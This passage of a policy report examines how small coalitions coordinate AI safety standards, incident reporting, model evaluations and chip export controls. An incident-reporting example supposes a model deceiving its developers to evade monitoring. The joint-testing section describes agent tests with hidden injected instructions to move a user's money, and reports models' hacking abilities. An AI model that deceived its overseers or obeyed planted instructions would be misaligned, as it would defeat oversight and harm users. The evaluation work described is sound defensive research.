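At the June summit the United States also gathered signatures for a separate text, the AI Opportunity Statement. By August, 35 countries had signed it, ten more than had signed the Pax Silica declaration. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories commit to favoring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. They also support wider access to AI, faster deployment and better digital infrastructure.

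This is the closest Pax Silica has come to a position on AI rules, and it points away from binding safety commitments. Helberg had taken the same position in New Delhi in February, when he presented the partnership as a counter to efforts that might hold back technological progress, according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026). A government that signed the statement and later wanted to make developers test models before release would have to explain why its rule was not "strict regulation". Companies that opposed the rule could quote the statement against it.

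The effect has limits, though. Voluntary tests by a government institute fit with a pro-growth policy, and a narrow legal duty that covers only the most capable models might too. The EU has kept its AI Act since joining Pax Silica. After the June signing, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Axios that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

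The United States has restricted its own frontier models on safety grounds, but it acted alone. The National (2026) reported that at the June summit Helberg defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models, so that attackers could not use them against friendly countries. He said Washington was mainly concerned about threats to critical infrastructure and cybersecurity. Some partners wanted a say in how such limits are set. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister responsible for advanced technology, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process so that governments apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

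## Coordinating safety standards

The Emirati minister Omran Sharaf asked governments to apply similar standards to advanced models but did not say which kind of standard he meant. People in AI policy use "standard" for at least four things, which differ mainly in who has to obey them.

| Kind of standard | Who writes it | Example | What happens to a developer that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political principles | Governments | The Quad's technology principles, 2021 | Nothing |
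| Voluntary code | Governments or industry | The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | Perhaps some bad publicity |
| Technical standard | Experts in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI systems, 2023 | It cannot get a certificate that some customers want |
| Legal duty | Legislatures and regulators | California's SB 53, 2025 | A fine |

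Methods for testing models, which the safety institutes are trying to agree on, would be technical standards.

Voluntary text can gain legal force. A technical standard binds nobody when ISO publishes it, but a customer can write it into a contract, and a regulator can accept compliance with it as evidence that a company has obeyed the law. New York will make companies' own safety promises enforceable. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first breach of its framework and $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI, an American publisher on insurance and risk. A coalition without legislative power could therefore write text that gains legal force if it persuaded developers to copy it into their frameworks.

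### The Quad's two sets of principles

In September 2021, the Quad's leaders issued their first technology principles, *Quad Principles on Technology Design, Development, Governance, and Use* (Biden, Morrison and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that technology developers "should also build in safety and security-by-design approaches" and that suppliers should be transparent and accountable. They also opposed using technology for authoritarian surveillance, terrorism and disinformation. They did not mention AI, define "safety" or name anyone to check compliance.

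Press coverage at the time read more into the text than it supported. The Register's *'Quad' group seeks to set security standards for global tech industry* (2021) described a plan for new global security standards, and The Hindu interpreted much of the wording as being about China, which the leaders had not named.

In May 2023 the Quad released a second set, the Principles on Critical and Emerging Technology Standards, on how other bodies should write technical standards. The four governments supported work that is led by industry, open to everyone affected, and based on consensus. They listed safety among the qualities standards should prioritise, alongside privacy, security and the management of bias. The principles mention AI once, in a line about inclusive data sets. The governments called them "voluntary principles" for standards bodies to "consider and follow".

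Both texts are political principles, and there is little sign that anyone has used them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) catalogues AI policies in its *Global AI Initiative Database* (2025). An official added the 2021 principles almost four years after the leaders issued them, listing the White House as the responsible organisation and placing them in a category for national policies. No government seems to have based a test, a certificate or a regulation on either text. At most, the 2023 principles may have shaped the Quad's later talks on 6G standards.

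The 2023 principles would also make it awkward for the Quad's four governments, which favour open, industry-led standards, to draft an AI safety standard among themselves. It would be more consistent for them to agree on a proposal and take it to ISO, where China also takes part. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must agree both to start work on a standard and to approve the draft. Each country has one vote, so the four could propose a standard but could not start work on it or pass it alone.

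### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7 is small enough to count as minilateral. Its members are Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, and the EU also attends its meetings. It has gone further than the Quad. Its leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, in the same city and on the same weekend as the Quad summit that produced the principles on standards.

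In October 2023 G7 leaders published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with 11 actions that include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, and marking AI-generated content. In March 2024 G7 ministers promised a way to monitor use of the code and asked the OECD to help. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025, with 39 questions under seven themes. Any organisation based in an eligible country that develops or uses advanced AI can answer, and the OECD publishes the answers. A simpler second version followed in May 2026.

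By late November, the OECD's public list showed 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from about 44 organisations, 16 of which reported in both years.

| Country of the organisation | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 0 |
| Others | 6 | 5 |

The growth came mostly from organisations far from the frontier. Of the 19 newcomers in 2026, the Canadian company Cohere is the only well-known developer of large general-purpose models. The others include RATP, which runs the Paris metro. A South Korean preparatory school has reported twice. OpenAI and Anthropic reported in both years, but Amazon has not repeated its 2025 report, and Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are not on the list.

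The reports also contain less safety information than their number suggests. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the first 24, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on specific models, so readers could rarely compare them directly. Most organisations did not distinguish current practices from planned ones. They described attacking their own models to find weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Some of the leading developers relied heavily on links to documents they had already published. An official could not tell from these reports alone whether OpenAI tests its models more strictly than Anthropic does.

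The second version makes comparison easier because it combines tick-box answers with written ones. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026 build or use AI agents, which carry out tasks through tools such as email or a code editor. Twenty of the 26 report specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data the agent can reach, which determine much of the harm it can do. The OECD does not verify any of these answers, so outsiders cannot tell from the reports whether a company does what it reported.

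### The rules at home

A coalition that wanted more than a code would have to work through its members' laws. Among the Quad's jurisdictions, only three American states have laws that impose safety duties specifically on frontier developers.

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | What it requires of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | No general AI safety law | Nothing specific |
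| California | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York | RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Cooperate with government measures; no penalties |
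| India | AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | Nothing new; existing laws apply |
| Australia | National AI Plan, December 2025 | Nothing new; existing laws apply |

The federal government, which negotiates for the United States abroad, is the part of the American system least willing to regulate. Two days after the Quad's Manila summit, Bloomberg reported, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". California's SB 53, by contrast, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's legislators moved their act closer to California's before it took effect, but Pozza, Scott and White note that they kept the much shorter deadline for incidents. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois audit requirement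 as the first in any state.

Congress might replace all three laws, though the measures described here are still proposals. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. It would create federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers, and restrict state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act followed in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's activity in an emergency and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). In September Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate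 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

A federal law of this kind would help a coalition, because Washington could then promise its partners a duty that it enforces itself. But the bills could leave partners with less than they have now. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the FRONTIER Act does not tie its override of state laws to its federal duties. If a court struck down the duties, the override would survive, and developers would face neither the state laws nor the federal duties.

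Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act set up a headquarters led by the prime minister and lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise the companies responsible, but it imposes no fines. At a side event to a meeting of the AI safety institutes in Vancouver, the Japanese researchers Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi presented ideas for aligning the act with the G7's Hiroshima AI Process (*Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2025). Japanese companies already file many reports under that process, so the government could ask for them under the act without imposing much new work.

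India's guidelines rely on existing laws, such as those on information technology and data protection, and recommend a national database of AI incidents. Australia's government went furthest towards binding rules when it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, including testing and human oversight. It dropped them in its National AI Plan of December 2025 in favour of existing laws and a new safety institute.

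### Four claims behind small-group standards

The case for having a small coalition set safety standards is that common standards benefit everyone, a small group can agree on them faster than a large one, its members can put them into force at home, and companies will then follow.

Common standards save companies work. The French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA compared the new Hiroshima questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, match the rules strongly or partially. A company that has gathered evidence for the EU can therefore reuse much of it.

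But Bogen and colleagues suspect that companies may resist better comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices. When the University of Tokyo researcher Arisa Ema and colleagues interviewed 11 participating companies, they heard objections to ranking or scoring the reports. A common standard can also weaken protection. If New York replaced its 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days, developers would have one deadline, but New York would hear of some dangers 12 days later. Harmonising helps safety only if the common rule is about as strict as the strictest one it replaces, and companies have most reason to oppose a rule that strict.

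Small groups agree quickly on non-binding texts. The Quad needed six months from its first summit to its first principles, and the G7 needed a little over five from the Hiroshima summit to its code. The G7's code also came after leading American developers had made similar voluntary promises to the White House in July 2023. The EU took more than three years to bring the AI Act from proposal to law, but the comparison is unfair because the AI Act carries fines. California is a better comparison for binding rules. Its governor signed SB 53 less than nine months after a senator introduced it, and its legislature did not have to negotiate with any other. The G7 also needed help from a much larger organisation to follow up its code, and it took 21 months from the summit to collect reports from companies.

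The claim that members can put standards into force is the weakest of the four. Japan, India and Australia could pass laws, but they have chosen not to impose safety duties on frontier developers, most of which are in the United States. American diplomats can promise to support a standard, but they cannot order the California or New York legislature to adopt it. All four Quad governments could immediately endorse another voluntary code without new laws, but the G7 already has one they could use.

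Many companies follow voluntary codes when compliance requires only a report. But Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped shape the Hiroshima questionnaire had filled it in. Commitments that might be more burdensome tend to leave companies some discretion. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting and Government Notifications* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's framework, under which the company will "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. Google DeepMind would decide which information is relevant and which authority is appropriate to notify.

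Governments could use their own spending to encourage companies to follow a code. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments count good Hiroshima reports in a bidder's favour when they buy AI. This would probably work better on companies such as Fujitsu and Infosys, which sell services to governments, than on developers whose income comes from elsewhere.

### What a shared 72-hour rule would need

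Incident reporting is a good test of these claims because New York has already written a rule that others could copy. The slides for NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a workshop at the US standards institute, define incident reporting as formal notification to a designated authority. Information sharing is the looser, continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list seven choices that any reporting system involves:

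- its policy goal
- who reports, and to whom
- which incidents count
- whether companies must report near misses or only actual harm
- how the authority enforces the rule
- whether people can report anonymously
- what happens after a report

To adopt a 72-hour rule for reporting critical incidents at frontier developers, the four Quad governments would first have to define an incident. Under California's law, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A coalition worried about rivals or criminals would want to know about the theft before anyone was hurt. The OECD's 2025 common framework could supply a shared form, but its definition of an incident includes damage to property and violations of human rights, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), and would produce a very large number of reports. For comparison, Japan's privacy commission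 received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data in the first half of October 2026, or about 55 a day, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

The governments would also need to agree on when the 72 hours begin. In New York, they start when the developer determines that a critical incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose staff at a San Francisco developer discover at 9 a.m. on a Monday that a model in ordinary use has been deceiving them to get around its monitoring, and that this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If the incident qualifies in both states, the developer must report it to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday and to California within 15 days. If the developer sees an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require it to alert an authority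 within 24 hours.

Japan, India and Australia would receive nothing automatically. New York's office can choose to pass reports to other government bodies, but the law as IRMI describes it does not specify whether that includes foreign ones. The US Constitution also bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent, so New York could not easily promise its reports to Japan. The three governments could require local companies that use the model to report problems, but those companies would probably not know what the laboratory had discovered.

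| Country | Nearest existing duty | What a shared rule would still need |
|---|---|---|
| United States | New York's 72 hours and California's 15 days for frontier developers | A federal rule, or matching state deadlines, and a federal agency with authority to send reports to partners |
| Japan | Companies report data leaks; designated critical-infrastructure operators have had to report cyber incidents since 1 October 2026 | A duty on AI developers, with penalties that the AI Promotion Act lacks |
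| India | Companies must report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours | A rule that also covers dangerous behaviour by a model when nobody has attacked it |
| Australia | Critical-infrastructure operators must report cyber incidents within 12 or 72 hours, depending on severity | A law that covers AI developers, and a body to receive their reports |

Japan's infrastructure rule, described in Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), is a useful precedent because it replaced voluntary sharing with a legal duty. India's example shows that a 72-hour deadline is not especially demanding. But four matching laws would mostly cover developers in the United States, which could do more with a single domestic rule and a promise to forward the reports.

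New York's law may offer a way to coordinate reporting standards without waiting for Congress. Its office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standard is at least substantially equivalent to New York's. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal version, and breaking that version becomes a violation of New York law. The Commerce Department could therefore write guidance with the Quad partners, including a clause on sending reports abroad. This would still depend on New York accepting the guidance, developers opting in, and an administration that opposes robust regulation being willing to write it.

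Partners would struggle to notice if Washington stopped forwarding incident reports. From January 2028 New York's office must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed each year. If that included a count, and the office reported nine incidents while Tokyo had received four, Japanese officials could at least ask about the difference.

Japan, India and Australia would also need something to offer the United States in return. They have no frontier laboratories to report on, but their banks, hospitals and software companies use American models and may see failures or misuse that the developers miss. If the three governments collected reports of these problems and shared them only with partners that did the same, the United States would lose access if it withheld its own reports.

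## Sharing safety evaluations

Incident reports reach a government only after something has gone wrong. An evaluation can find the danger before a model goes on sale, but allies benefit only if the institute that ran it can share test methods, test results, access to unreleased models, or classified findings. Each of these is harder to share than the one before, mostly because more people can refuse.

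A test method consists of the tasks, the software that runs them, and settings such as the number of attempts a model gets. An institute can give all of this to a partner without any company's permission. The main risk is that published test questions end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the answers.

Results are harder to share because developers own closed models and usually provide them in confidence. A score can reveal an unannounced ability or the weak point of a safeguard, and some details would help an attacker. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute recommends openness about an evaluation's purpose and method. Canada's institute would withhold datasets on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards,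 along with successful methods of bypassing safeguards.

Access means giving testers the model itself or a private connection to it. The developer has to agree, and in 2026 the US government has sometimes had a say too. Testers often want a version without safeguards, because refusals may hide what the model can do, but a thief would want that version too.

Sharing classified findings requires cleared staff, secure channels and normally an agreement between the governments. By long-standing custom, the recipient also needs the originator's consent before telling a third country, so the United Kingdom would have to ask the United States before passing a classified US finding to Japan.

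| What institutes share | Who has to agree | Public record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | The institutes | Three joint exercises and one best-practice document |
| Test results | Usually the developer | British-American reports on two models in 2024; a British report on one restricted model in 2026 |
| Access to unreleased models | The developer, and at times Washington | Britain has had it since 2023, with an interruption in September 2026 |
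| Classified findings | The government that classified them | None announced |

### The institutes' network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the NeurIPS research conference, and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the name change as marking a renewed focus on the science of testing.

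The new name also dropped the word "safety", which Britain and the United States had already removed from the names of their own institutes. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The narrower focus on measurement probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. However, the members have agreed to study how to measure a model's abilities without promising what they will do if the results are alarming.

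In February 2026 the members published points of consensus, including that evaluators should state the purpose of a test before running it and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. The members left open which information evaluators should share or withhold, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

The first best-practice document followed in July 2026, when the network met in Seoul during another research conference. It is for outside evaluators who test models for businesses and governments. Much of the advice is practical, such as dividing test items into separate sets, with two to five items for first experiments, most of the rest for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20 to 30% for the final score. Adjusting prompts on the questions used for the final score will overstate what the model can do.

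The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science limited the document to automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers. It left out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they could not otherwise do. These tests bear most directly on hacking and biological weapons. The members plan to turn to agents next, but they took 20 months to agree on automated evaluations, the easiest category.

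### Three joint tests

The institutes have learned more from testing models together than from drafting guidance. For the San Francisco meeting, American, British and Singaporean experts led a pilot that tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on general academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts missing from a text it had just read, and on questions in several languages. The testers concluded that small differences in method can greatly change the scores.

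The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models that seem safe in English are safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get past safeguards. Both software and human reviewers graded the answers.

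For the third exercise, published in July 2025, the institutes moved from chatbots to agents. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave each agent a task and a set of imitation tools, which behaved like email or a banking service but did nothing in the real world. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), they describe three kinds of task:

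- openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport
- innocent requests in which a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to someone else
- innocent requests that were easy to handle badly, such as posting a batch of tweets when one of them contained a password

The researchers list 79 tasks for each of the two risks, or 1,422 in total across nine languages. This is close to the figure of about 1,500 in the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*.

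The agents passed only about 40% of the tasks in English, slightly more than in other languages overall. The best result in any language was about 57% for the larger, closed model and 35% for the smaller, open one. The highest pass rates in the earlier test with chat prompts were around 99%, but that test used different models and topics. The low pass rates do not mean that agents caused harm in most of the tasks, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not use its tools.

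The two software graders disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. An institute that relied on software alone would therefore sometimes report an agent as safer than people would judge it to be, and it would struggle to compare its results with those of a partner that used a different grader.

Britain led the other strand, on hacking. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and the Australian institute ran two open models on two public sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and Intercode. They began with identical settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Each institute then changed different settings. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, worsened one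 model's results and barely affected the other's.

The testers also found bugs in their own virtual machines, which the models had run into in 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks were still solvable by other approaches, but the bugs may have made the models look less capable than they were. A government that receives only a score cannot see such problems, so institutes need to share test logs as well as results.

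The third exercise was real cooperation, and small institutes contributed to it. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the hacking transcripts. But the institutes did not name the models in their published results, and said they were mainly interested in the method. The exercises have given the institutes practice in testing together, though none involved warning a partner about a particular product.

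### Who took part

The United States is missing from the published participant lists for the second and third exercises, which both name Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten participating countries, but the detailed reports are more likely to be right because the network has only nine member countries. American officials still hosted the San Diego meeting, and CAISI's draft guidance shaped the best-practice document.

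India is not a member of the network, although it has an AI safety institute and the members planned to meet at its AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The agent tests included Hindi and Telugu, but other countries' institutes supplied the language skills.

Only two of the four Quad countries, Australia and Japan, took part in the second and third exercises. A Quad testing programme would therefore have to bring in India from outside the network and persuade the United States to take part in joint testing, which it has not publicly done since the pilot. Open-weight models would be the natural ones to test first.

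### How institutes get unreleased models

CAISI gets closed models through voluntary agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

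Developers often give CAISI models with weaker safeguards or none, and their agreements with CAISI allow testing in classified settings. Experts from across the US government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST mentions no foreign partner among the participants. CAISI's agreements with the Japanese and Korean institutes, made under the technology pacts of October 2025, do not oblige it to share results.

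The British institute has tested leading models before release since the government set it up in 2023, also with the developers' consent. It has a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind. In late 2024, the British and American institutes worked together to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published joint reports on what the models could do in biology, hacking and software development. The institutes have since co-written a paper on how to analyse evaluation logs.

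Other allies could read the joint reports when they were published. No government has announced a standing arrangement that gives Australia, Japan or South Korea the unpublished results of British or American tests. Britain and the United States may still share some results through intelligence channels, particularly with Australia, a Five Eyes member.

### The Mythos models and allied access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because the model was good at hacking, the company gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. It called the programme Project Glasswing.

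Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test Claude Mythos Preview and publish its findings in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the model might do worse against a well-protected company.

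When an attack succeeds only some of the time, an evaluation's result depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose an attack's true success rate is 30% and each attempt is independent. An institute would have a 70% chance of seeing no success in one attempt, 34% in three, and about 3% in ten. Two competent institutes could therefore send their governments opposite reports on the same model.

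The Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that a few Indian organisations also got Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, but does not name them. They got it from a company, not through the Quad or the institutes' network.

In June, Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide after a US export control order, iTnews reported in *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed it to supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). More than 100 companies and institutions qualified, and The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) describes them as American. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by mid-July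 the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute first. The Financial Times reported that this had never happened before with a major model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. But the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, when Mythos 5.1 was already out.

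The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. An official explained the request by saying "they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The aim was to make American systems secure before partners got the models. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before the story broke (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

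The Telegraph reported that by 11 October the administration had reversed itself and American developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interprets this as a softer stance on international safety work. Trump and Prime Minister Andy Burnham had met in New York on 22 September, but it is unclear whether British pressure caused the change.

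Commentators disagreed about what Britain should do after the Mythos 5.1 decision. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought Britain's AI strategy should not rely on the country's AI Security Institute (AISI) for more than another two years, because Washington increasingly treats the American lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory.

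The October reversal is evidence against the bleakest version of McBride's view, but Britain had still lost its access because of a request that required no law or public explanation. Mandatory testing would help less than Newton-Rex suggests. Britain could require a test before a model goes on sale there, but a developer could launch elsewhere first, and an American export order could forbid the developer to comply. Brundage's point suggests that Britain has bargaining power if its institute finds problems that CAISI would miss, because Washington and the developers would lose those findings by shutting it out.

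The gap between American and allied users has not closed. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that approved American government security teams could use Mythos 5.2, the fourth Mythos model in under eight months. If Washington tests each model first and new models come out every two or three months, an ally that gets access last may always be testing the previous version.

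### A danger found three weeks before launch

Suppose the British institute is testing an American company's unreleased model three weeks before its launch. With the safeguards removed, the model breaks into a copy of a water utility's control system in four of ten attempts, using a previously unknown flaw. The test is confidential, and the institute would have to consider separately whether to share the results with each possible recipient.

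| Recipient | Can the institute tell them? | What could they do? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes, that is the purpose of the test | Strengthen the safeguards, delay the launch or limit who gets the model |
| British ministers and cyber officials | Probably, since the institute is part of a government department | Warn British utilities; ask the company to wait |
| CAISI | Probably, if the developer agrees | Repeat the test; advise a government that can restrict exports |
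| The EU's AI Office | Only with the developer's consent | Ask the developer for information, and under the AI Act request that it restrict the model |
| Australian and Japanese institutes | Only with the developer's consent, and Britain's or America's if the finding is classified | Warn their own utilities |
| Indian officials | Not through the network; perhaps through contacts between cyber agencies | Warn their own utilities |
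| The public | Usually after launch, without the details | Press the company and governments to act |

An institute that finds a danger in a model before launch can most easily tell the developer, which is also best placed to act. If the developer agrees to delay the launch, nobody else needs to know at once. The decision is harder if the developer refuses because it thinks the danger is exaggerated or that a rival will launch a similar model the same week. The institute could then warn its allies without permission, but companies that supply models voluntarily might stop giving it early access to later ones. Most institutes would probably tell their own government and the developer's, and leave the decision to them.

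Washington would be the most powerful recipient, as the June order shows. It would also have reason to protect American utilities first, which was the stated aim of the September request. Under that policy, the British institute might not have had access to the model three weeks before launch.

Three weeks' notice before a model launches is enough time to warn a utility, but perhaps not enough to protect it. The warning matters most on launch day, when paying customers first get the model and some try to defeat its safeguards. Utilities have longer to prepare for a similar model that anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models match the hacking skill of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A partner warned three weeks before launch would have roughly five to eight months before a comparable open model appears.

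The kind of danger determines what a partner needs. If the model can find flaws in software, a warning alone does little, because the Australian utility still doesn't know which flaw to fix. Britain could report that flaw to the software's maker, but the model will find others, and the utility's defenders would need access to the model, the hardest thing to share, to look for them. If the model can help a novice make a pathogen, partners have less need of the model or the details. They could tighten checks on orders of synthetic DNA after a message that gives only the type of danger and its severity.

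The institutes could settle part of this before an emergency. An access agreement could state that, if a test crosses a set threshold, the institute may tell named partners which model it tested, what kind of danger it found, how severe the danger is, and when the developer plans to launch. The notice would not include methods or prompts. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime already do something similar when they tell each other about exports they have refused. Developers might accept such a clause more readily than open-ended sharing because it reveals few trade secrets. The US government would also have to accept it, and its partners would still need to decide how to respond to a notice.

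## Coordinating controls on AI chips and chip-making machines

A partner that receives an alarming test result cannot order a foreign developer to act on it. Governments have more control over hardware, because exporters of advanced chips and chip-making machines already need licences. They can use licensing to deny compute to a rival, or to supply it on condition that the buyer accepts safety rules, such as reporting large training runs or admitting inspectors. Since 2022, they have used it almost entirely for denial.

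### How an export control works

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia wants to buy a server full of Nvidia processors.

1. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets a technical threshold. For AI chips the main one is a score that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The line is 4,800, and Nvidia's H100, the standard AI processor of 2023, scores about 15,800.
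2. BIS decides which destinations, buyers and uses need a licence above that line.
3. The exporter classifies its product, checks who the buyer is and who owns it, and applies for a licence if the rules require one.
4. Officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.
5. After delivery, inspectors may visit the buyer to see whether the goods are still there.

BIS can also act on one suspicious buyer without changing the general rules. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which notifies the company that it needs a licence to ship to a specific customer (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

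The United States also claims authority over goods that never enter the country. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia is not an ordinary American export. US law can still cover it in two ways. A foreign product falls under US rules if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a licence even for a product with no American parts if its maker used certain American software or machines. Practically every advanced chip factory depends on both. In 2020 Washington applied the rule to Huawei, one of TSMC's largest customers, and TSMC stopped supplying it that September.

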